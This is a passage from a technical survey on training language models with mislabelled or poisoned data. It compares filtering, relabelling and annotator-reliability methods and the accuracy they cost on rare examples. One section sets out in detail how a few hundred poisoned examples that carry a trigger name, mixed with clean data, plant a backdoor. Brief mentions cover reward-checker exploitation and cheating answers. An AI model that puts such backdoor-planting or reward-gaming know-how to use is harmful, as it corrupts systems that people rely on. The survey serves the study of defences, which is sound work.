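|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 4–7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0–13 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 8–15 |

Early and middle layers worked best in every model except RoBERTa-Large, the oldest and smallest. In Mistral-7B, accuracy after retraining was 10 to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst, which was usually the output layer. Cancellation did not explain these differences, because its measure, C, had little or no correlation with final accuracy.

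For Llama-3.2-1B, filtering with even the best layers worked no better than removing examples at random, although it removed many mislabelled ones. Vitel and Chhabra found mislabelled examples at both ends of this model's ranking, so many of them were scored as helpful.

The output layer did poorly partly because of how the researchers combined the influence scores. They normally averaged each training example's scores over many validation examples, which lets a few very large values dominate. When each validation example instead voted for the training examples that seemed to hurt it most, one method using Mistral-7B's output layer rose from 12th place to joint first.

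The best layer also varies among the methods based on hidden states. Spectral signatures worked at many of the later layers of image classifiers, and best near the end. RepT usually worked well at the last layer, but it could find harmful answers from almost any layer. CANARY detected contamination perfectly from layer 4 onward, with the widest gap in the middle and later layers. The choice of layer hardly matters when the signal is this strong, but it mattered more for the mixed errors in Vitel and Chhabra's tests and for the harmless examples that LARF looks for, where the middle layers often did best.

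A layer that is good for finding corrupted examples may not be the right one to restrain during training, because it can reveal an error that the model has stored somewhere else.

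## Does down-weighting or removing suspect examples restore the model?

Down-weighting or removing suspect examples can restore much of a model's lost accuracy, but the best results came from correcting wrong labels rather than only discarding the examples. In tests on short texts with 40% of the labels wrong, a method called Delora recovered 71% to 96% of the lost accuracy, using GPT-4o to relabel the suspect examples. On one of those tasks, discarding the suspect examples instead recovered only 37% to 49%.

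The methods in this section assess an example by its loss, by whether several answers agree with it, or by who labelled it, rather than ranking examples by their hidden states as RepT and LARF do. They all treat late and early layers alike, so they are the baseline a late-layer method would have to beat.

Removing most of the bad examples may not be enough if an attacker planted them. A few hundred planted examples mixed with clean ones can create a backdoor, even if thousands of them have no visible effect alone.

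### The small-loss rule

All these methods change the quantity that training minimises from a plain sum of losses to a weighted one:

L = Σ w(i) · loss(i)

As before, a weight of 1 for every example gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 removes an example.

The small-loss rule sets w(i) to 1 if an example's current loss is below a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Like early stopping, it relies on models fitting correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. Suppose four training entries have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0, and the last wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital. With a threshold of 1, the rule drops that entry and keeps the others.

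A poor first selection corrupts the next one because the selection depends on the losses of the model being trained. If the Sydney entry passes the test early on, the model trains on it and raises Sydney's probability from 0.05 to, say, 0.5. The loss falls to 0.7, and the entry then passes every time. If the rule drops a correct but difficult entry at the start, the model never trains on it, so the entry's loss can stay high and the rule keeps dropping it.

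Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, found that the rule can do no better than picking examples at random. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three classification tasks and changed 40% of the labels at random. Between 59.8% and 60.2% of the examples that the rule accepted had correct labels, compared with the 60% expected from random picking.

That may be because the implementation was poor, or because the large model memorised the wrong labels before the rule could take effect. Kim and colleagues' CleaR also uses losses to judge labels, and it gave clear gains in their own tests on BERT.

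### Delora

Yuan and colleagues designed Delora to break the circle by using one model to select the examples and another to learn from them. It works as follows:

1. Add two LoRA corrections to the same frozen model, one meant for clean data and one for noisy data, and train both on the contaminated set.
2. In the early epochs, penalise changes to the noisy LoRA, so that the clean one absorbs what the model learns first. Then relax that penalty and tighten a similar one on the clean LoRA, so that the noisy one absorbs the errors.
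3. After a warm-up, also train the pair to tell right labels from wrong ones. Labels that GPT-4o agrees with serve as right, and randomly changed labels serve as wrong.
4. Accept an example if its loss is lower with the clean LoRA than with the noisy one.
5. Show GPT-4o some accepted examples and ask it to relabel the rest.
6. Train a new classifier on the accepted and relabelled examples together.

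The noisy LoRA gives each example its own threshold. If a hard but correct example had a loss of 1.5 with the clean LoRA and 4.0 with the noisy one, Delora would keep it, whereas a fixed threshold of 1 would reject it.

The table shows the recovery fraction R for Delora and three other methods when 40% of the labels are changed at random. Co-Teaching trains two networks that choose low-loss examples for each other, and NoiseAL combines low-loss selection with help from a large language model.

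| Task | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 40% wrong | R, Co-Teaching | R, CleaR | R, NoiseAL | R, Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 98.6 | 90.2 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 58.1 | 49.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 97.0 | 64.6 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The two methods that recovered the most both used another language model. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on the good-or-bad reviews without training on the task, so using it as the classifier would have given an R of 0.83. It scored only 71.4% on question types, well below even the contaminated model, so Delora's success there must also depend on the examples it accepted.

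Yuan and colleagues also tested Delora on question types without the relabelling step, discarding the suspects.

| Wrong labels | R, suspects discarded | R, suspects relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 40%, random | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 20%, always the next class | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 40%, always the next class | 0.37 | 0.89 |

In the last row, 99% of the examples Delora accepted had correct labels, and it accepted 97% of all the correctly labeled examples. Discarding the rest should have left a nearly clean dataset a little over half the original size. Yet the model trained on it scored 91.5%, seven points below the model trained on all the data with correct labels. The smaller dataset seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the reason is unclear.

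Delora also helped with naturally occurring errors. On a set of Hausa texts with about half the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 60.1%, and on Yorùbá texts with a third of the labels wrong, it rose from 67.0% to 78.6%. Co-Teaching scored lower than ordinary training on both. These tests had no clean-label scores, so R is unknown. Delora needed 13.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 10.4 for a single LoRA, and it also required calls to GPT-4o.

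### Agreement as a test of correctness

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method for models that write free text, as most chat models do, rather than choosing from a classifier's short list of labels. The method needs no outside help. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and checking its work. If both answers agree with the recorded one, RobustFT accepts the example. Otherwise, the model answers again with a few similar accepted examples as a guide, and a review step combines its answers into a new label. RobustFT keeps the half of these new labels in which the model was most confident.

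The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, biomedical questions and the tone of financial news.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary, 30% wrong | Ordinary, 70% wrong | RobustFT, 30% wrong | RobustFT, 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.3 | 59.5 | 37.3 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Biomedical | 72.0 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Financial news | 75.5 | 79.7 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 76.2 |

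RobustFT's gains over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data are very large, but it beat the untouched model, which a developer who distrusted the data could have kept, by only 0.7 to 8.9 points. The smallest of those gains is doubtful because it comes from the financial test with 70% of the labels wrong, for which the paper also reports a score of 73.2, below the untouched model's. Luo and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on clean labels, so their results do not give a recovery fraction.

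On general knowledge, RobustFT lost only 0.6 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 30% to 70%. This may be because it accepts a label only if the model already gives the same answer. But that rule also flags correct labels that would have fixed the model's mistakes. The KL penalty has the same weakness. A model trained with RobustFT may therefore learn little from the labels, correct or wrong, beyond what it can work out for itself.

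The financial results support this reading. SelfLabel, a comparison method, scored 82.8% at every contamination rate, which suggests that it trained the model on its own answers and ignored the recorded labels. It beat RobustFT when half or more of the labels were wrong.

### Learning which annotators to trust

When several people label a dataset, a developer can judge the people instead of the individual examples. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, gave each annotator a reliability β between 0 and 1, which the model learns during training along with its other weights. For a question with K possible answers, REALM assumes that annotator i picks answer y with probability

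β(i) · P(y) + (1 − β(i)) / K

where P(y) is the model's own probability for y. A perfectly reliable annotator matches the model's prediction, and a completely unreliable one guesses at random. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, and needs no information about annotators except who labelled what.

REALM does not set example weights explicitly, but its gradient has the same effect. Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by

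w = β · P(y) / (β · P(y) + (1 − β) / K)

On a question with four possible answers, the weights for a recorded answer would be:

| Annotator's reliability | Model gives the answer 5% | Model gives the answer 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

If a trusted annotator writes "Sydney", the model still learns from the entry at 64% of full strength, so a good annotator can correct the model. It almost ignores the same entry from an untrusted annotator. The weight still depends on the model's own prediction, as in the small-loss rule, but β depends on everything the annotator has labelled, so one early mistake has less effect.

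Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three sizes of the language model Flan-T5, from 80 million to 780 million parameters. They simulated three annotators with different accuracies, each of whom labelled a third of the questions. These are the recovery fractions, calculated from average scores on five multiple-choice tests.

| Accuracy of the three annotators | Share of labels wrong | R, small | R, medium | R, large |
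|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 63% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 37% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

PIQA, a test of physical common sense, inflates the highest figure. Each question has two options, so an annotator with 10% accuracy picks the wrong one 90% of the time. The large model learned to pick wrong answers too and scored 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while REALM scored 76%. Without PIQA, R for the large model falls from 0.73 to 0.54.

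The PIQA scores also cast doubt on the results for annotators who make consistent errors. Each PIQA question has two options and therefore only one wrong answer, so consistent and random errors should be identical. Yet ordinary training scored 75.6% with consistent errors and 26.3% with random ones. The data with consistent errors probably contained fewer wrong labels than the researchers intended.

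REALM also did well with real annotators, who labeled Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. Ghiasvand and colleagues chose the 150 workers who agreed most often with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, so skill varied unusually widely. The medium-sized model scored 84.6% with ordinary training on all their labels, 93.5% with REALM and 96.3% with the reference labels, which gives REALM an R of 0.76. Taking a majority vote before training gave an R of only 0.03. Dawid–Skene, a much older statistical method that estimates each worker's error rates before training, gave 0.60.

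When trained annotators of similar skill labelled the data, REALM made almost no difference, scoring between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best alternative. It requires a fixed set of answers and a record of who gave each one, and developers using web text usually have neither.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label affects the model differently. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program rewards the ones whose final answer matches the recorded answer. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

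A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the right answer is 42, but the recorded answer is 24. Of eight attempts, five reach 42, two reach 24 and one reaches 7. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two attempts that reach 24 get an advantage of 1.73 and all the others get −0.58. Training therefore moves the model toward 24 and away from 42. If none of the attempts had reached the recorded answer, the model would have learned nothing, as with the SWE-Gym tasks that it never solved.

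Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answers. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
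| No training | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary training | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 | 36.6 |
| Random selection | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote, ignoring the labels | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Online label refinement | 41.9 | 44.9 |

With active wrong labels, small-loss selection left the model worse than before training. Yang and colleagues explain that in this kind of training a small loss often means all the attempts succeeded or all failed, so the model learns nothing from the problem. That would explain slow progress but not a decline. Another possible reason is that the active labels were the model's own wrong answers, so a mistake the model makes confidently matches its label and can look like a clean example.

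Online label refinement corrects labels instead of dropping them. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it finds the most common answer among the model's attempts at each problem. That answer replaces the recorded one if its share of the attempts has been rising by more than 0.05 per epoch and it has also been the most common answer over the course of training. If the share rose from three attempts in eight to four, five and then six over successive epochs, it would be rising by 0.125 per epoch, which is above the threshold.

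The gain depends heavily on that threshold. With active wrong labels, a threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9, but 0.025 gave 35.4 and 0.075 gave 36.8, both close to the 35.5 from ordinary training. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the method added only 1.2 points with active labels and 0.3 with inactive ones. Yang and colleagues did not report a run with all the labels correct, so R cannot be calculated.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did include clean runs, and their results are discouraging. They rechecked a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely mislabeled and found that at least 16% of the labels were right. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half the labels wrong, using five algorithms that other researchers had proposed as improvements, including one that corrects for noise and was given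 the true noise rate. All five scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean labels, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the same bad labels.

Correcting the labels by hand did help. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Models trained on the corrected set were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than models trained on the original.

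*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found reinforcement learning more tolerant of wrong labels. Most models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed about as well as those trained with none. Qwen models withstood 70% in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama models performed worse at 50% on graph problems.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a program wrongly rewards a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones, and these errors are random, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

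J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions gives a J of 0.2. One Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% after training with these flips, compared with 75.9% without them. But errors that the model can exploit are far more damaging. In one experiment, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

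### When clean data strengthen the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) described cases where adding good examples to a dataset made the harm from its bad examples much worse. This is surprising because it seems natural to expect bad examples to do less harm when there are fewer of them and more good ones around them. The effect is named after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

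In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German, then asked to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Only replies that were plain lists of numbers were kept, so the data contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model trained on such data can pick up a trait from the model that generated it if both started from the same weights.

A new copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then mixed those lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

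Longer training does not explain the change. When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had needed, it still gave no German replies. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its replies were in German.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the contamination rate. The share of German replies was zero when none of the lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and zero again when all of them were.

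They found the same pattern in three other settings.

| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from Michael, answered with outdated bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Answers that cheat on a task, under an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |

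In the bird experiment, the clean examples were requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use. The digit experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect is not limited to language models. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 produced the backdoor, while adding the same number of other digits lowered the error rate to 6.2%.

The inoculation prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. When every training example included this prompt, the model gave hardly more misaligned answers after training than before. The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers under an ordinary prompt, which left a fifth as many examples of cheating. Misalignment more than doubled under the inoculation prompt but stayed at about its original level under the ordinary prompt.

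### Conditions for the effect

Homeopathic learning requires a feature that appears in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, the German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

The clean examples also have to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions cut the share of German replies to zero. This requirement was less strict in the inoculation experiment, where general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%, though mathematics problems did not raise it.

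There have to be enough poisoned examples as well. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones.

Limiting the model's capacity did not help. In Gemma-3-4B, LoRA corrections of rank 1 learned the backdoor about as well as those of rank 64, so the low ranks that limited memorisation in Steele's tests would not protect against it. The optimiser mattered more. The model learned to answer Michael in German with AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but never with plain gradient descent.

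Some poisoned data changes a model's behavior even when it isn't mixed with clean data. Gemma learned to answer in German when trained on 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Training only on risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned, and adding clean examples mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 poisoned lists. Its answers looked normal, but its hidden states near the output had moved slightly toward those of a model told to speak German. The shift was 100 units for prompts that mentioned Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In a model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift for prompts that mentioned Michael was 600 units.

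### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Each contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the examples don't show which of the two goes with German. The model links German to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

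They illustrate this with ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients. Suppose each example has a task feature u and a weaker trigger feature v, and y is the amount of the unwanted trait. The model chooses coefficients b₁ and b₂ to minimise

Σ (y − b₁u − b₂v)² + b₁² + b₂²

If 100 poisoned examples have u = 1, v = 0.3 and y = 1, the task feature alone could fit them with b₁ = 1, at a penalty of 1. Fitting them with the trigger alone would require b₂ = 3.33, at a penalty of 11.1. The optimal solution therefore relies mostly on the task feature, with b₁ = 0.91 and b₂ = 0.27. In an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael, the task is absent and the trigger contributes only 0.3 × 0.27, or 0.08.

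Adding 1,000 clean examples with u = 1, v = 0 and y = 0 lowers b₁ to 0.01, because a large b₁ would give wrong predictions for all of them. To fit the poisoned examples, b₂ then has to rise to 2.97, and the trigger now contributes 0.89. The poisoned examples are unchanged, but their effect on a conversation with Michael is 11 times as large.

For n poisoned and m clean examples of the same task, the trigger's contribution in this example is

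1 / (1 + 11.1/n + 11.1/(1 + m))

The contribution approaches 1 only when n and m are both large, which is why the backdoor needs poisoned and clean examples together. The model predicts that no number of poisoned examples can create a strong backdoor on their own, but Gemma did learn one from poisoned examples alone. The model also leaves out the optimiser.

### Filters that leave some poison behind

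Clarke and colleagues did not test filters, but their results suggest that a filter might remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave the model vulnerable. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned lists and none of the clean ones. The remaining 500 poisoned lists are about the number at which Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor.

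The regression suggests that relabelling would be safer than deletion. A relabelled example pairs the trigger with a clean answer, so it is direct evidence that the trigger does not go with the trait. A deleted example provides no such evidence. The table extends the case above, with 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, and gives the trigger's contribution after a filter is applied.

| Poisoned examples caught | Deleted | Relabelled |
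|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 95 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Deletion has to remove 99 of the 100 examples to bring the contribution back to what it was without any clean data. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on language models, but it would be easy to check by repeating the German experiment with part of the poison deleted or relabelled.

Testing a suspicious batch by training on it alone could also mislead a developer. The 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed this test, because the model trained only on them never replied in German. A better test would be to train on the batch mixed with clean examples of the same task, then try prompts containing any name, tag or phrase found only in the batch. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data from different sources, though they have not tested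 this as a defence.

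## Why does resisting bad examples cost accuracy on good ones?

Rare but correct examples can be hard to distinguish from errors during training, because the rest of the data predicts neither. Methods that stop a model from memorising errors therefore also tend to stop it from learning rare but correct examples. In experiments on data with no added errors, some of these methods lowered accuracy by up to several points, some made no difference, and some improved the model. When accuracy drops, it tends to drop most on rare groups and rare facts.

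### A rare truth and a common mistake

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one training entry, a man is listening to music on his iPod in the first sentence and on an mp3 player in the second. The correct label is "follows", but "iPod" and "mp3 player" appear together only once in the training data. In a hypothetical second entry, a boy is standing on a beach in the first sentence and a person is at the beach in the second, but an annotator has wrongly labelled it "does not follow".

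Suppose the training data includes a correctly labeled sentence about iPods and a mislabeled entry, and early in training the model gives each recorded label a probability of 0.1. Both entries then have a loss of about 2.3 and a prediction error of −0.9. A small-loss rule that keeps only entries with a loss below 1 drops both, and early stopping may leave both unlearned. Either method can prevent the model from learning the false label, but also the correct one, which would help it with other sentences about iPods.

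Other examples can help tell them apart. The data contain many correctly labelled entries like the beach one, so a method that compares similar entries could find the mistake. The iPod entry has no such neighbours, so nothing else in the data would reveal a wrong label.

### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) develops a theory about examples like the iPod entry. It divides the data into many small kinds, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, and assumes that a model cannot reliably label a kind it has never seen. In a long-tailed dataset, many kinds appear only once. Some of these will appear again in new data, and others are oddities that almost never will. Because a single example does not show whether its kind will appear again, the best policy is to learn them all.

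Feldman proved that, when all the labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (number of single examples the model fails to fit)

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n training examples:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over all kinds.

Suppose n is 10,000, one kind in 100 has a frequency of one in 10,000, and the rest have a frequency of one in a million. About 73% of the single examples then come from the very rare kinds and are almost useless. But τ is still about 0.28/n, because the other 27% are worth learning. Ignoring 1,000 single examples would add about 2.8 percentage points to the error.

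Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible model has an error of about 15%, and a model that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

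If some labels may be wrong, the accuracy lost by ignoring a single example is multiplied by the difference between the probability that its recorded label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. As long as this difference is positive, the model does better by learning the label, even though it will memorise some errors. The beach entry is an exception because the model can infer its correct label from similar examples.

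One objection comes from experiments by Arpit and colleagues, who found that some kinds of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, so they had not stopped memorising. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) raises a different doubt, about how well the theory's assumptions describe typical datasets.

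### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and gave each training image a memorisation score:

(chance of giving its recorded label when trained with it) − (chance when trained without it)

If networks predict an image's recorded label 95% of the time when they have trained on that image, and 15% of the time when they haven't, the image scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual photographs and mislabelled ones.

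On ImageNet, 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

The researchers also looked for individual training images that strongly affected a particular test image. In CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, they found 1,015 such pairs. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some of the benefit of these training images is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But in more than 80% of the pairs the influence was weaker, and most of those pairs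 were similar-looking images from different sets.

Zheng and Jiang found a smaller effect in text. Removing the 30% of film reviews that their model had memorised most lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. Many of the memorised reviews were mixed, such as a negative review that begins by praising the film's premise.

Differential privacy provides another test, because it formally limits how much any one example can affect a model. Feldman cites experiments in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. Better training techniques might recover some of the lost accuracy.

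### Rare groups and rare facts

A small group supplies fewer training examples, so more of its kinds of example appear only once. Feldman calculated the effect for two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping memorisation scores at 0.5 lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in experiments with differential privacy, which reduced accuracy more for less common groups.

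Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar pattern for facts in a language model. They split weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the loss would change if each one were altered, averaged over many texts. This average is high for components used for many texts and low for those that store a single passage. They removed the components with low averages from the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25 in OLMo-2 7B.

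After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9%. It kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions answered from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Accuracy on the rarest type of fact, the names of companies' chief executives, fell by 78% of its original value.

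The same kind of edit helped when the model had memorised wrong labels. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 10% of its labels randomised, then edited its first and last layers. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Filters for pretraining data can also remove more from some groups than from others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that filters for harmful text further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a widely used list of blocked words removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Overall scores can hide such losses. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only English captions raised image models' scores on Western-centred tests but lowered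 their performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups. These filters look for harmful or unsuitable text rather than wrong answers, so the risk they show is related to that of resisting bad examples but not identical to it.

### Do late layers hold the rare examples?

If late layers stored only errors, restraining them would barely lower accuracy on good examples, but the evidence on what they store is mixed. Feldman and Zhang took an image classifier trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on different subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation, useful or not, was already in the earlier layers, so restraining the last layer alone would probably prevent little of it and have little effect on accuracy.

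Zheng and Jiang, however, trained only the last two of their language model's six layers, plus the output layer, and the examples it memorised there were still useful. The OLMo edit was also made fairly late in the model's 32 layers. Neither experiment tested whether restraining late layers lowers accuracy on good examples more or less than restraining early ones.

Training late layers on corrupted text after the main training can reduce accuracy much more. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a finished model's last four layers on misspelled text, to make it tolerate typing errors, reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks to nearly zero. A learning rate ten times lower preserved accuracy on clean text but improved accuracy on misspelled reviews by only 5 to 8 points. Adding the errors during instruction tuning instead kept accuracy on clean text within a point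 of the ordinary model's. The collapse can't be attributed to the choice of late layers, because the learning rate clearly mattered and the paper didn't test other layers.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can discard more good examples than bad ones when errors are rare. If 1% of 10,000 examples are bad, a detector that catches 95% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones would discard 95 bad examples and 495 good ones.

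| | Bad examples | Good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 100 | 9,900 |
| Removed | 95 | 495 |
| Kept | 5 | 9,405 |

About 84% of the removed examples were good. With 10% of the data bad, the same detector would remove 950 bad examples and 450 good ones.

Losing 495 typical examples out of 9,900 good ones would probably do little harm. But suppose 500 of the good examples belong to a rare group, and the detector flags 300 of those and 195 of the other 9,400. Its false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the rare group has lost 60% of its data.

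Something similar may have happened in the experiments in *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026), which fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on three public datasets without adding errors. The main filter, Confident Learning, trains models on three-quarters of the data and uses them to check the remaining quarter. It flags an example when the models predict a class other than its label with unusually high confidence. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

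| Task | Training examples | Share removed | No filter | Filtered | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 4% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable | 8,524 | 18% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 35% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |

On the second task, 82% of the examples the filter removed came from the smaller class, sentences labeled unacceptable. Nobody checked how many of those labels were wrong, but the model did worse without these examples. The filter helped only on the smallest dataset, where the gain of 1.3 points amounts to about four test examples.

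Even an example with a wrong answer can be worth keeping. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 worked solutions with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on one mathematics competition and 53.3% on another, while the model trained on the correct solutions scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Filtering out the wrong answers had removed many of the long attempts at hard problems. It had also removed more than half the data, and the paper did not test a random sample of 421 solutions, so the lower scores may be partly due to the smaller training set.

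### When is protection worth its cost?

The hypothetical method that lost 2 points on clean data and gained 22 on contaminated data broke even when one dataset in twelve was contaminated. In general, a method that loses c points on clean data and gains g on contaminated data breaks even when the chance that a dataset is contaminated is c/(c + g). For a method that loses 1 point and gains 9, that chance is 10%. It is different from the share of bad examples within a dataset.

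Protection may be worthwhile on average but not for a rare group. If the whole 1-point loss in accuracy on clean data falls on a tenth of the users, they lose 10 points each. If they would also gain 9 points on contaminated data, protection benefits them only when the chance of contamination is above 10/19, or about 53%.

*MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) provides the figures needed to calculate the break-even chance for a real method. The method trains a code model for a few epochs, groups the examples by loss, and drops those whose losses stay high. Zhao, Fard and Wu tested it on summarizing code and on classifying the purpose of software changes, both with no added errors and with 15% of the training summaries or labels corrupted. The table shows how much the method changed the score (BLEU for summaries and F1 for classification) and the resulting break-even chance.

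| Model | Summaries, no added errors | Summaries, 15% corrupted | Break-even | Purposes, no added errors | Purposes, 15% corrupted | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | +0.06 | +0.45 | always pays | −1.5 | +0.1 | 94% |
| CodeT5+ | −0.20 | +0.91 | 18% | −0.3 | +6.2 | 5% |
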